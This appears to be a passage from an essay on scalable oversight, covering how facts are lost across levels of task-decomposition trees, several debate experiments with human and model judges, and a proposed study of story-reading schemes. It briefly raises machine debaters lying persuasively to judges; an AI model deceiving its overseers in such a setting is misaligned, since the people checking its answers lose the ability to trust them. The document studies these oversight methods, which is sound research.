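The largest trees and chains that people completed had only a few levels. Extending the results to ten levels takes more than multiplication, because the answer depends on how often later workers restore what earlier ones lost, and small experiments measure that badly.

In an invented example, each level loses 10% of the relevant facts that reach it. In one scheme nobody can restore them. In the other, each level restores 30% of the facts that were missing, because workers can go back to the text. The share of the facts present at the next level is then

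0.9x + b(1 − x)

where x is the present share and b is 0 for the first scheme and 0.3 for the second.

| Levels | Nothing restored | 30% of missing facts restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 84% |
| 4 | 66% | 78% |
| 8 | 43% | 75% |

With two levels, the schemes differ by three points, which a small experiment would probably not detect. With eight levels, one scheme has lost more than half of the facts, while the other has almost stopped losing any. A good result from a small tree is therefore poor evidence that a large one will work, unless the experimenter also records what each level restores.

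Irving and Askell similarly thought that debate might correct the mistakes of judges above some level of ability and amplify those of weaker judges, though they called this threshold only an intuition. They also suggested that a comparison may generalise better than a score. An experimenter may therefore learn that one form of a scheme is better than another without knowing how accurate either will be on a whole library.

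The invented example supports this only in part. The scheme that restores facts is ahead at every size after the first level, but its advantage is almost unnoticeable in the small trees that are cheap to test. Adding a single restoration step would also make the scheme slower and more expensive, so someone who tested only two levels might reasonably leave that step out. To predict how a large tree would perform, researchers would have to run the same scheme on the same texts with two, three and four levels and see whether the losses slow down as levels are added.

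### Whether findings about people hold for other workers

Irving and Askell argued for using human debaters partly because AI systems could not yet debate in natural language. That reason no longer holds, but their others are more durable. An experimenter can train judges or replace poor ones, since the aim is to get good answers rather than to describe how people normally behave. A scheme's failure with people is also a useful warning. Irving and Askell thought it might even be more believable than a success, because they expected the problem to get harder with more capable AI systems.

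They worried most that an experiment would seem to support a scheme that doesn't work. Human debaters may be bad at lying because they lack practice or dislike it, and honest debaters would then win for a reason that might not apply to a machine. Judges might also recognise liars by their tone of voice or by how long they take to reply. Researchers need very good debaters before they can measure how good the judges are, and they may have to retrain the debaters if the task changes.

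OpenAI's announcement of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* says that lessons from human debates can transfer to machine learning. The paper itself predicts only partial transfer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a recent experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues that compared people and models as judges. They wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, about each of ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of a language model, and chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

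The five experiments with people produced 507 judgments. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence for debate than it appears. The people who read debates started well below 50%, so if the debates had only made them unsure and they had then guessed, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. That rise would account for more than half of the gain. The smallest groups that fit the published percentages are 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups of that size, the debate group's final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and chance could easily explain its nine-point lead over consultancy.

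The models' results were mixed. After reading a debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Several other models hardly changed, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. So the title is a little too sweeping. The comparison with people is also uneven, because most of these models could already answer many of the questions before reading the debate and had less room to improve.

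Carro and colleagues hid no text from their judges either. They think debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. If they are right, their result is weak evidence about a combiner who starts with no information about a story. With a new story, people and models would also start more equally, since neither could know the answer in advance.

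Their results for groups bear more directly on decomposition schemes. Among people, a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time after the debate, and group discussion of the debate added nothing. Among models, increasing the panel from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement. In panels of three copies of the same model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion more often (25.8%) than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). Replacing three human subworkers with three copies of one program may lose much of the benefit of having three, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

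Time limits also complicate comparisons between people and programs, because a person's score depends on the time allowed and a program isn't restricted in the same way. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), 48 people had 40 seconds to read a story on a single screen and 15 seconds to answer a question about it. The researchers chose these limits to test how people keep track of things while reading, not how they solve puzzles. A program that beats people who have 40 seconds might not beat a subworker who has ten minutes.

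### Judges who can see the problem

In the hidden-text experiments, a judge may do better because someone found the right passage for her or because an opponent's criticism helped her reason. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal make this point about the QuALITY debates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). In their own experiments, the judges were language models that could see both the problem and the proposed answer, so nobody had to find anything for them.

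A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised scores by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, as in the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues.

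In Elasky and colleagues' study, the judge could see the whole problem and test the critic's claim against it. The study therefore measured checking on its own, which the hidden-text experiments can't do. But it had no human judges, and its design leaves out much of what makes a subworker's job hard. It can't show whether a judge would notice that something essential is missing from what she sees, or how often a worker with one part of the material leaves out what another worker needs. Either problem could make a decomposition scheme fail even if every worker perfectly checks what she is given.

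### The missing experiment

A direct test would give each person one chunk of a long story and have a combiner answer questions from their notes. It would also measure how accurately people answer from the question alone and after reading the whole story. No study seems to have done all this, though one could easily exist unnoticed in a neighbouring field such as education. *Dropping the Baton* comes closest in how it divides the work. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* has people answer questions about a document, but each person reads it alone.

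The experiment could use 20 new stories of about 5,000 words each, since people and models may already know published ones. Each story would be divided at paragraph breaks into ten chunks of about 500 words, and would have five questions with four options each. Writers would have to produce extra questions, because some will be answerable from a single chunk and have to be discarded. Irving and Askell's criteria suggest also checking that people who read the whole story agree on the answer, and that the wrong options are plausible to someone who hasn't read it.

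Six groups of people would then answer the same 100 questions.

| Group | What the person who answers receives | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The question and options | The floor |
| Full readers | The whole story, with no time limit | The ceiling |
| One chunk | The most useful single chunk | Whether the question needs several places |
| Informed notes | Notes from ten subworkers who knew the question | The scheme at its best |
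| Uninformed notes | Notes from ten subworkers who did not | The value of knowing the question |
| Marked sentences | The sentences that full readers marked as necessary | How well a combiner can connect the evidence |

The notes should have a fixed maximum length, perhaps 50 words, so that a subworker can't copy out her chunk. In the question-only group, nobody should see two questions about the same story, because one question can reveal the answer to another. All groups would get the same instructions and the same pay for a correct answer.

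The marked sentences help show which step failed. If combiners do well with them but badly with notes, the subworkers left out what mattered. If combiners do badly with both, they have trouble connecting the evidence. The marked sentences may make the task a little too easy, since people who know the answer chose them, so the experimenter should also count how many of the marked facts appear in each set of notes.

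Suppose the floor is 40%, full readers get 90%, and combiners with informed notes get 65%, so the scheme recovers half of the gap. Four teams for each question would give 400 answers, enough to measure the scheme's accuracy to within about five percentage points and the share of the gap recovered to within about nine. The true margins would be wider, because the answers concern only 20 stories and the floor and ceiling are also estimates.

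The informed notes would be the main expense. Four hundred teams need 4,000 notes. If the reading and writing for each note take a little over four minutes, the total is about 280 hours, or about $5,600 at $20 an hour, which is roughly what participants in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* earned. Uninformed notes are cheaper because one set can serve all five questions about a story.

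Small changes to this design would test the other premises. The experimenter could give a random half of the subworkers practice with feedback, to make the comparison of trained and untrained people which is missing so far. She could add a level of workers who merge the notes before the combiner sees them, and let some of these workers return to the chunks. To find out whether results for people hold for programs, she could replace only the subworkers with a program, then only the combiner. Comparing only all-human and all-machine teams might show no difference if the program wrote better notes than people but connected them less well.
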